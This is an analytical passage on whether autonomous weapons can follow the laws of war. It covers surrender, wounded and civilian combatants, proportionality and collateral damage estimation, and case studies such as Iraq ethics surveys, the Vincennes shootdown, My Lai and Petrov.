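Surrender may be the easiest of the hard cases to reduce to rules. The protocol protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and Wood points out that the attacker therefore doesn't have to guess what a fighter is thinking. Fighters have to show their intention, usually by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and software can detect both from camera images. Some South Korean sentry guns can reportedly recognise several signs of surrender and order people to give up.

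The ICRC is more doubtful, since there is no single agreed gesture of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to talk, though a program can hold fire in either case. A machine may also fail to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle from one about to shoulder it, but another second of video might solve that. The harder problem is that a programmed list of gestures will miss any that nobody thought of, such as a man with a broken arm kneeling and throwing his helmet towards the drone.

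A wounded soldier is harder for a machine to recognise. The protocol protects people who can't defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they abstain from hostile acts. A thermal camera can show that someone is lying down and hardly moving, but not whether he is unable to fight. An enemy may lawfully attack a sleeping soldier but not an unconscious one, and the two can look almost the same on camera. The ICRC adds that wounded people may gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy for help, and that their status can change within seconds.

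Wood replies that the law does not require every attacker to know all this. It protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, and what an attacker should recognise depends on the information available. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look before firing. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench can do neither, and the law holds the two to different standards. Wood thinks a drone's distance and sensors similarly determine what its users can be expected to notice.

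This is a fair account of how the law treats pilots, but an army shouldn't be able to reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. Wood does require that an autonomous weapon have at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, or that its users deploy it so that it can't kill them, for example for a single strike. The ICRC similarly warns that swarms of weapons without this ability could leave no survivors, which would be a separate war crime.

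In many civil wars, civilians carry weapons because nobody else protects them, so the rifle that a camera detects, usually the mark of a fighter, may belong to a farmer. Whether he is a fighter depends on whether he belongs to an armed group or on what he is about to do, and a picture shows neither. In case of doubt, the protocol requires that he be presumed a civilian. Wood therefore proposes that the weapon wait until he joins the fighting, for example by pointing his rifle at soldiers, and thinks object recognition can detect that. It probably can in most cases, but it would also flag a farmer who aims at a stray dog with a patrol behind it.

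A civilian who takes part in hostilities is a lawful target only while he does so. For example, he might stand at a window and tell a mortar crew by phone where its shells are landing. A camera can record him using the phone, but his status depends on what he is saying and to whom. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is taking part in hostilities if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell the weapons for his own profit, even though his actions look the same in both cases.

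Sharper images would not help with the thief, because the difference is not visible in them. Better recognition could even make things worse, because a program that has learned the face of a man who planted a bomb at noon will still match it at dinner, when the law protects him again.

### Rules that stay well inside the law

Nobody could write a rule that sorts all four of these people correctly from camera images. But the law forbids attacks on protected people without requiring an army to attack every lawful target, so a program could use a much narrower rule, such as "fire only at someone in enemy uniform who is shooting, and stop if he drops the weapon or falls". This rule doesn't define a combatant, since it leaves out drivers, cooks and sleeping soldiers, but nearly everyone it picks out is a lawful target, provided the recogniser works.

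This is a strong reply to the critics because it is consistent with their point that no set of rules can capture the whole of the judgement. Wood recommends something like it for civil wars, where a cautious program would treat lookouts, porters and bomb-planters as civilians until there was conclusive evidence against them. The military drawback is that the weapon would let the man with the phone go on directing shells at its own side.

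*Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) introduces 43 fictional scenarios from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In one high-stakes scenario from *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a sniper wounds a soldier on patrol and keeps firing from a civilian building in a crowded district. Commanders could use an autonomous weapon to strike the sniper, to protect the soldiers who close in, or to cover the stairwells, rooftops and alleys in case the sniper runs.

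The narrow rule might work while the sniper is at the window, if sensors have traced the shots to a known floor and the rooms around it are empty. It would be useless on the stairs, where a sniper who has left the rifle behind looks like a resident hurrying out of a building under fire. Persi Paoli and colleagues list civilians on the same routes as a risk of using the weapon there. They also ask whether the weapon's target would be the sniper or the sniper's location. If it is the location, anyone who comes to the window will match the target.

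### The reasonable commander

Proportionality raises a different problem because two officers can agree on every fact, including how many civilians will probably die, and still disagree about whether that number is excessive. Lawyers usually settle this by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague proposed this standard in 2000. The committee also said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not give the same weight to civilian harm and military advantage.

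The tribunal later used a similar test in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test depends on what the attacker could have known at the time. Wood traces that principle to the trial of Lothar Rendulic and other German generals after the Second World War. Rendulic had laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came, and the judges assessed his decision on the information he had then.

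The proportionality standard allows a range of acceptable answers. Reasonable commanders might differ over whether five civilian deaths are too many for destroying a bridge, but none would accept 500 for killing one rifleman. A written rule could easily forbid the attack on the rifleman. For the bridge, whoever writes the rule would have to choose a number within the range, and commanders who chose a different number within it would not be wrong.

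Nobody can calculate the right number because the two sides of the comparison have no common unit. Planners can count expected deaths, but military advantage comes as ground gained, guns silenced or days saved. As a formula, an attack would be unlawful if

H > k × A

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Nobody has a unit for A, and no treaty gives a value for k.

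A rule is still possible. Courts face a similar problem when they award money for a lost hand, and they still set a figure. But k can't be derived from facts and arithmetic alone, so whoever chooses it makes a moral decision in advance about attacks they haven't seen.

The inputs to a proportionality judgement also change with the situation. The ICRC notes that destroying identical objects can bring different military advantages as the wider battle changes. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole, so destroying one radar may count for much more if it is part of an assault on an entire air-defence system. Attackers also have to count indirect harm that they can reasonably foresee, such as the deaths of patients after a strike cuts power to their hospital.

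### How armies already use numbers

Armies put numbers on part of the problem through collateral damage estimation, a procedure for predicting how much harm a strike will do to civilians. The American version, set out in an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has five levels. At the lower levels, planners check whether any civilian or protected building lies within the distance at which a given weapon could do harm. If one does, they may consider a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another direction of attack. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties using tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night.

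Suppose a bomb would affect 400 square metres of an apartment block. The table gives three people per 100 square metres at night, and planners expect a quarter of the people in the affected area to become casualties. The estimate is 4 × 3 × 0.25 = 3 casualties. If only a third as many people are at home during the day, the estimate falls to one, and the planners may advise waiting until morning.

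Commanders also work with a cut-off for expected civilian deaths, above which they need approval from someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. The cut-off determined who made the decision, but it could not determine whether a strike was lawful, because a strike expected to kill 40 civilians can be lawful and one expected to kill two can be unlawful if the target is trivial.

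The American method also leaves out people walking or driving past, and the effects of secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. Because the estimate is an average, a figure of three deaths may mean that three people are certainly at home, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of a wedding party of 30.

The main limitation of collateral damage estimation is that it doesn't measure the military value of destroying the target. Sharkey separates an "easy" proportionality problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, from a "hard" one, deciding whether the attack is worth that harm. Collateral damage estimation helps a lot with the easy problem, as would Arkin's proposed ethical governor, but the commander still has to decide the hard one.

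### Three deaths and a mortar

Suppose planners expect a strike on an enemy mortar team to kill three civilians nearby. In one situation, the team is sitting idle in a yard. In another, it is shelling a shelter full of people from the same yard. A program that caps civilian deaths at three permits the strike in both situations, and one that caps them at two forbids it in both. Most commanders would surely wait in the first situation and fire in the second, because silencing a mortar that is killing people is a far more concrete and direct advantage than destroying one that may not fire again until tomorrow.

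The designers can patch the rule by setting the cap at one for an idle mortar and ten for a firing one. But the shelter may have emptied an hour ago, or the team may be down to its last shell. A friendly patrol may be two minutes away and able to capture the crew without hurting anyone. The idle team may be waiting for a crowd to come out of a mosque. Each possibility needs another condition, and every yes-or-no condition doubles the number of caps someone must set. Many of the conditions also depend on information a drone doesn't have.

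Patching is still useful, because a long table that careful officers wrote in peacetime might do better than a tired lieutenant with 30 seconds to decide, as long as the officers anticipated the facts that turned out to matter. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, suggested in 2012 that armed forces could set cautious caps for each type of target in advance and adjust them as the battle changed. He doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage by themselves.

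Sari adds that nobody can estimate the harm or the advantage of a strike without knowing what the weapon will hit and what surrounds it. If the weapon chooses its own target, that information exists only after launch. Sending the weapon's sensor data to a person for assessment slows the attack. The weapon could make the assessment itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that present AI cannot do this adequately.

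The remaining option is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects that a strike would put civilians or their property at risk. This sets the cap on civilian harm at zero, which removes the need to weigh that harm against military advantage. It has the same drawback as the narrow rule for distinction. In a town, somebody's house or car is nearly always within range, so the weapon would hardly ever fire.

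### Judgement without written rules

The philosopher John McDowell stated the objection in general form in a 1979 essay about virtue. He argued that however carefully someone writes down what a good person would do, applying the code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. On his account, good people act by seeing which feature of a situation matters most, rather than by following a code.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this to autonomous weapons in 2015. They argue that if no list of rules can capture moral judgement, then it must take some other ability, such as moral imagination or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations. They think robots cannot have such abilities even in principle. (They also make a separate objection, that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if all its decisions were correct.)

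The mortar example fits McDowell's description, but his argument concerns rules that somebody could write down, and a trained network does not need such rules. In principle, developers could train one on thousands of past cases and the decisions experienced commanders made in them. It might then treat the idle mortar and the firing one differently without anyone having written a rule about mortars. McDowell's argument does not rule out that a network's arithmetic could reproduce a good commander's decisions. The critics' claim that machines can only apply rules is therefore false if "rules" means ones that somebody could write down.

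Purves and his colleagues could reply that the network would only be imitating judgement. That may be so, but imitation can work well even when nobody can write down the rules. Phones recognise their owners' faces, though nobody has written out what makes one face different from another. If the aim is to avoid unlawful strikes, the network should be judged by how often it fails and whether it fails more often than soldiers do.

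Training data would be much harder to get for proportionality decisions than for face recognition. Developers have millions of pictures of faces whose identities nobody disputes, but far fewer records of these decisions, and people disagree about whether the decisions were right. If three military lawyers split two to one over a strike, the developers have to choose which answer the network should learn. Courts have ruled on too few strikes to supply the labels. A network trained on commanders' past decisions would learn their habits, including the bad ones.

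Learning also makes a weapon harder to inspect. The ICRC (2026) warns that AI makes autonomous weapons much more unpredictable, particularly if it is non-deterministic, meaning that it can respond differently to the same input. Designers therefore have to choose between written rules, which are easy to check but too crude for cases like the mortar, and a trained network, which might handle those cases though nobody may be able to explain why it approved a particular strike.

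Wood answers that a weapon needs to be predictable enough for a particular mission, and that its users can make it more predictable by limiting the targets it may engage and the explosives it carries. This is reasonable for a network that recognises tanks, because testers can count its mistakes. It is much less convincing for a network that judges whether harm is excessive, because testers would first have to agree on what counts as a mistake.

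### Whose judgement the law requires

Schmitt's main answer to the critics separates whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether someone is using it unlawfully, so it does not depend on what machines can judge. Even a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians can be lawful in an empty desert or far out at sea, because the commander already knows that no civilians are there and can apply the law without relying on the weapon to make the distinction. Wood makes the same point about rifles and bombs, which can't tell people apart either.

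The main legal positions differ over who has to make the judgement and whether they can finish making it before launch.

| Position | Who has to judge | Can they finish before launch? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and Asaro | A person, for each use of lethal force | No | States should ban these weapons |
| Schmitt | The commander | Yes, with enough knowledge of the area | Lawfulness depends on where and how commanders use them |
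| Wood | The commander | Yes, if the weapon is predictable enough for the mission | Some uses are unlawful and others obligatory |
| ICRC | Commanders and other users | Only under strict limits on targets, area and time | Ban weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest |
| Sari | People, but a machine may carry out parts of the task | No, because the specific target is not yet known | The law does not reserve every legal assessment for people |

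Wood argues that using an autonomous weapon is sometimes obligatory, and gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work there, including cleaners and secretaries, and Wood assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but it would also kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Attackers must take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, so Wood concludes that the law requires them to use the drone.

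One objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks her out and shoots her, which distinction forbids. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks, and that with either weapon they directed their attack at the headquarters. The ICRC instead counts a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a person or object. On that view, the drone's shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian.

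The two sides disagree about what counts as one attack, and better software would not settle that. Wood's conclusion also depends on the army knowing its drone's mistakes well enough to predict three to five deaths. Wood compares the drone only with a bomb. If a raid by soldiers were feasible and would spare more civilians, the same duty would favour the raid.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about the duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, shows how people and machines can share these tasks. Before launch, people decide that certain types of radar are military objectives and store their signals in a library. The weapon then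 detects a signal, compares it with the library and attacks the source, or breaks off if the radar goes silent.

The Harpy has little room for legal error because the radar signal it looks for is also what makes the radar a target. A weapon that uses a camera and a trained recogniser to search an area for artillery has more room for error, because it relies on visual features that are only a proxy for the legal category. Sari thinks that more of the duty falls to the machine in that case.

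The ICRC says people must make the legal assessments, and must do so before they activate the weapon. Sari objects that the duty concerns the specific object the weapon will strike, which nobody can know at that point. If only people may carry out the duty, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

The ICRC's partial answer is that commanders must make sure every possible strike would be lawful. If only enemy warships could trigger the weapon in a stretch of sea, the commander can judge that the attack meets the rule of distinction without knowing which ship it will hit. This works only where the commander knows what is there, so Sari's objection still holds in a town. For the same reason, the ICRC wants such weapons limited to small areas, short missions and places without civilians.

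Persi Paoli and colleagues leave the legal conclusions to the states that use their UNIDIR scenarios. In every scenario, they ask whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one. They also report that many of the disagreements about how the law applies to these weapons come from much older disagreements about what the law means. Commanders can work with the law while its meaning is disputed, but a programmer would have to choose an interpretation before writing it as rules.

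## What emotion and values do in human decisions to fire

Courts imagine a reasonable commander who is calm and well informed. Real soldiers may be frightened, exhausted, furious or devoted to the people beside them, and all of this affects whom they shoot. Arkin sees freedom from emotion as one advantage of machines. Many of his opponents think that only someone who can feel what killing means should decide to kill. Both sides rely on claims about how people behave, and there is evidence on some of them.

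### How emotion enters a decision

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed in the 1990s that bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, mark options as good or bad before a person has thought them through. If an option resembles one that turned out badly, the brain recreates some of the unpleasant feeling, and the person avoids the option or slows down. Damasio had seen patients with damage low in the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about money and work, and he thought they had lost these markers.

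His group at the University of Iowa tested this with a card game. Players draw from four decks. Each card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Ten cards from a $100 deck carry $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250, while ten from a $50 deck carry $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks. Sensors showed that they began to sweat slightly before reaching for a $100 deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept drawing from the $100 decks.

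Critics have offered other explanations. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland ran the game with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed an unconscious signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference for them. When they reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage played as well as healthy people. There is decent evidence that the brain regions that handle emotion also matter for good decisions, but much weaker evidence that bodily feelings guide those decisions.

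If Damasio is right, a soldier's markers come from experience, which in war can consist of a few terrible events. A soldier who saw a man set off a bomb with a phone may feel alarm at every man with a phone. That alarm is useful where phones are often used to set off bombs, but dangerous where they hardly ever are. Similarly, a recogniser's false alarms matter more where real targets are rare.

Threat also narrows attention. In a 1987 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a restaurant customer who either pointed a gun at the cashier or handed over a cheque. Viewers looked at the gun more often and for longer than at the cheque, and those who saw the gun remembered the customer less well. Kerri Pickel later found that people also remembered a man less well when he carried a raw chicken into a hair salon, so surprise may explain some of the effect. Either way,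 a soldier staring at a rifle has less attention left for the child behind it.

Attachment to comrades can lead to both care and revenge. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) mentions veterans who described uncontrollable rage after losing a close team member. Many soldiers also find anger helpful. In a study reported in Public Health Post's *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?*, 36 per cent still did at a three-month follow-up. Those who found it helpful also reported more mental health problems, though the study couldn't separate cause from effect.

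### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

In August 2006 a team of US Army medical experts began surveying 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. It was the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, or MHAT IV, and the first to ask about ethics. The team chose units that had seen the most combat, according to an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal, so the answers don't describe the average soldier. A fifth team repeated the questions in 2007. Warner and colleagues give the soldiers' answers from both years:

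| Soldiers who said that they... | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

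Other publications give somewhat different figures for 2006. The news story *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) reports that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent Iraqi. Some of the gap may arise because the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) adjusts many of its percentages for rank, sex and months in Iraq. By any of these figures, a large share of the troops would not commit to reporting a killing.

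Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

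Anger was linked to misconduct. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that about 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines had mistreated non-combatants, either by hitting them or by damaging property when there was no need to. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat and of those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

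The evidence on loss is weaker. About two-thirds of the troops knew someone who had been seriously hurt or killed, or had a casualty in their own team. The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, linked the answers on torture to seeing friends injured. This is plausible, but the published summaries don't compare the conduct of troops who had lost a friend with that of troops who hadn't.

In a closer study of one brigade, Warner and colleagues found that, among 421 soldiers, those with symptoms of post-traumatic stress had about four times the odds of having mistreated someone. The link disappeared once they adjusted for how much combat each soldier had seen. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds by about 7 per cent, so ten points nearly doubled them (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). Only 28 of the soldiers admitted mistreatment, so these estimates are rough. The Army's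 2007 survey did find a link between mental health and mistreatment after adjusting for hours spent outside the base, but hours are a cruder measure of combat than a count of experiences such as being ambushed or encountering bodies.

The brigade had also taken a short course in battlefield ethics. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders discussed film clips with their own subordinates, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers in a rage. Warner and colleagues compared the 421 soldiers surveyed after the course with 397 from the same brigade surveyed before it. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 42 to 64 per cent. The share who admitted hitting or kicking people fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop could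 be due to chance.

There was no untrained group to compare them with, and soldiers who had just heard what their leaders expected may have given more acceptable answers. But the second group had also seen more combat, which would normally make conduct worse. The laws of war were the same before and after the course, so if the improvement was real, it probably came from hearing a sergeant or lieutenant take those laws seriously. General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, also appealed to values in response to the MHAT IV results. "Adherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy," he wrote to the troops, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

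### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner accurately. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the last seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

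The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. A crewman checking for identification signals picked up a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

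The code was probably real but came from a different aircraft. The crewman had set his equipment to listen at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The equipment followed a moving target only if its operator adjusted it by hand, so it may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

The airliner climbed steadily throughout, and the captain received correct altitude reports until the plane was about 15 nautical miles from the ship. Then the petty officer who relayed information about air tracks began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same data but didn't check it, and later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him.

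The captain, Will Rogers, was watching large screens that couldn't show altitude. He had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He had declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because he wanted better evidence. He gave the order at around ten miles, when the airliner was at about 13,000 feet.

The investigators called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested scenario fulfilment, meaning that once the petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigators also raised a more mundane possibility, that he read out the range and he or his listeners took it for altitude. An approaching aircraft's range keeps falling, so this would have sounded like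 a dive. Even then, the mistake would have been easier to make because everyone was expecting a dive.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He reasoned that an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings, and that it could still have attacked from 13,000 feet.

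Crowe's argument weakens the claim that a program would have done better. The airliner would have survived if the programmers had required a dive before the ship could fire. But programmers who agreed with Crowe would have left that condition out, and their program could have shot down the airliner even with every number read correctly. Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, so even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, the track would still have carried the label "unidentified assumed hostile".

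Seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles, the crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, decided that the same aircraft was not hostile, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The society is not a neutral source, but it is believable that the Sides' crew judged the aircraft more clearly because they were not in the gunfight.

### Thompson, Petrov and the naked soldier

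Feelings and values can also stop people from shooting. On 16 March 1968 American infantrymen killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Mines and booby traps had killed and maimed members of their company in the preceding weeks, and many of the men wanted revenge. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw bodies in a ditch and then soldiers advancing on villagers hiding in a bunker. He landed between the soldiers and the villagers and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if the Americans shot at the villagers. He got other helicopter pilots to fly the villagers out. Furious, he then reported the killings to his superiors, and an order to stop followed.

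A rule could have prevented at least some of the killing, because the law already forbade it. A robot with Arkin's governor would not have shot anyone it recognised as a civilian. But the company had been told that civilians would have left for market by seven that morning, and that anyone still there would be an enemy fighter or a sympathiser. A target description based on that briefing would have included everyone in the village, and a machine would have carried it out even without anger.

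It is much harder to imagine a rule that would have produced Thompson's intervention. He threatened soldiers on his own side to protect people he had no orders to protect. A programmer could write "threaten friendly troops if they are massacring civilians", but an army would have good reasons not to install that rule. A recognition error could turn the robot on soldiers who were doing nothing wrong, and an enemy could try to cause such an error. Thompson saw bodies in a ditch, spoke to the men on the ground and worked out what was going on.

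Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. According to *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, the Soviet military was already on alert because it feared retaliation for shooting down a civilian airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in control of nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

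Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar had seen nothing, and that he didn't trust the new satellite system. Programmers could have turned all of this into a rule, such as "report an attack only if it involves at least 50 missiles or radar confirms it". Nobody had done so, because the designers hadn't foreseen this kind of false alarm. Under such a rule, waiting for radar to confirm a small attack would also have used up much of the warning time.

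Petrov also spoke of a gut feeling and said he had put the odds at about even. If so, he couldn't decide on the evidence alone, and his choice depended on which mistake he thought was worse. A false report might have started a nuclear war, while a missed attack would have left the Soviet leaders less time to respond. Designers could program a machine to weigh the two mistakes the same way.

In his 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected soldiers' accounts of what he called the naked soldier, an enemy they could lawfully have shot but were reluctant to. George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a man ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot and might have missed, but he also felt that a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature. The poet Robert Graves had a bathing German in his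 telescopic sight. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

The bather Graves described and the man Orwell saw holding up his trousers had neither surrendered nor been wounded, so the law did not protect them. A programmer could add a rule for each situation, but the next such case would be different. A general rule to spare anyone who is no threat at the moment would cover both men, but it would also cover sleeping soldiers, cooks and most headquarters staff. No army has agreed to such a rule.

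An army could still adopt such a rule for robots that have only themselves to protect. This would make mercy more dependable than it was with Graves, whose scruple delayed the shot only as long as it took to hand the rifle to someone else. However, enemies who knew the rule could exploit it by looking harmless until the robot had passed.

### A wrong decision on good evidence

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recounts leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, and radio intercepts showed that the enemy was tracking it and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. A bullet hit one Ranger, and a ricochet hit another and nearly blinded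 him.

Reports that agree are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose each of three reports is right nine times out of ten, and that before any report the enemy is as likely to be there as not. If the reports are independent, the odds that the enemy is there are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If the second and third observers see an enemy only because the first report told them to expect one, their reports add nothing, and the odds are 9 to 1. A commander who doesn't notice the difference will feel almost certain despite a one-in-ten risk of being wrong. Ramos's platoon may have been in this position, since men who know the enemy is close are more likely to take any movement to be the enemy.

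Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But all the information he had that day agreed, so AI would have had no contradiction to flag. A reliable display of every Ranger's position might have been more useful than a better analysis of the same reports.

He nevertheless concludes that a machine should not make the decision to kill in close combat on the ground. In his view, soldiers infer what people intend and weigh social cues, while "AI computes; it does not judge." He gives the examples of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window, who may be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot.

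The story gives this conclusion little support, because an experienced officer with elite soldiers and constant air support still misjudged the situation. It isn't evidence for machines either, because a machine with the same inputs and an ordinary threshold for firing would probably have fired too. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. That matters for accountability, but it doesn't show whether people or machines are more likely to shoot the wrong person.

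Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as the open ocean or structured airspace. The Vincennes case suggests caution even there, because more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf region in 1988 and warships often couldn't tell aircraft apart.

### Human failure and human mercy

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The Iraq survey and the Vincennes case support his argument, but human failures don't show that machines would do better.

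The Iraq survey can't show whether robots would kill fewer civilians. Its questions about soldiers' conduct covered insults, property damage, blows and bending the rules of engagement, and didn't include unlawful shootings of civilians. A robot wouldn't curse at anyone or smash up a house out of spite, but the survey provides no rate of wrongful killing by soldiers to compare with a robot's.

Militaries can also reduce human failures without replacing the humans. If the results from the ethics course hold up, an hour or so of discussion prevented a good deal of misconduct. After the Vincennes disaster, Fogarty recommended identification equipment that follows a moving target and an option to show altitude on the large screens. The fair comparison for an autonomous weapon is a trained soldier with good instruments, since an army that can afford the weapon can probably afford the training and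 instruments too.

Taking away anger removes only some of the reasons for atrocities. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic violence marked some of modern history's most destructive episodes, including colonial wars and genocide. Killing on that scale takes planning and obedience, and an unemotional machine is well suited to both. A governor that refuses unlawful orders would help, unless the people giving the orders can change it.

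Opponents of these weapons sometimes make the reverse mistake and treat mercy as normal because people are capable of it. Thompson and Petrov are famous because what they did was unusual. Soon after the Second World War, the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of American riflemen had fired their weapons in a typical action. Later writers took this as evidence of a deep reluctance to kill. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected the data.

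The ethics-course surveys contain a more encouraging result. Before the course, 34 of the 397 soldiers said they had seen a comrade mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped one from doing so. Some of the 20 may have exaggerated, and the two groups may not overlap much. Still, soldiers who had the chance to intervene seem to have done so fairly often. Interventions like these are probably much more typical than one as dramatic as landing a helicopter in front of one's own infantry.

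Even rare refusals can matter because soldiers differ. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to join in a massacre. If they decide independently, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one refuses (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A hundred robots running the same program on the same information would usually all refuse or all obey, so if the program has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, there is about a 95 per cent chance that none of the robots refuses.

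One refusal may not be enough to stop a massacre. Several soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, but the killing continued. If 100 robots run a program that reliably prevents attacks on civilians, none of them will attack civilians, and no commander could promise that of 100 frightened and grieving men. Whether all the robots attack civilians or none do depends on what their programmers write, how well the robots recognise civilians, and who can change the software before an attack.

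## Language models in military tests: machines that weigh considerations

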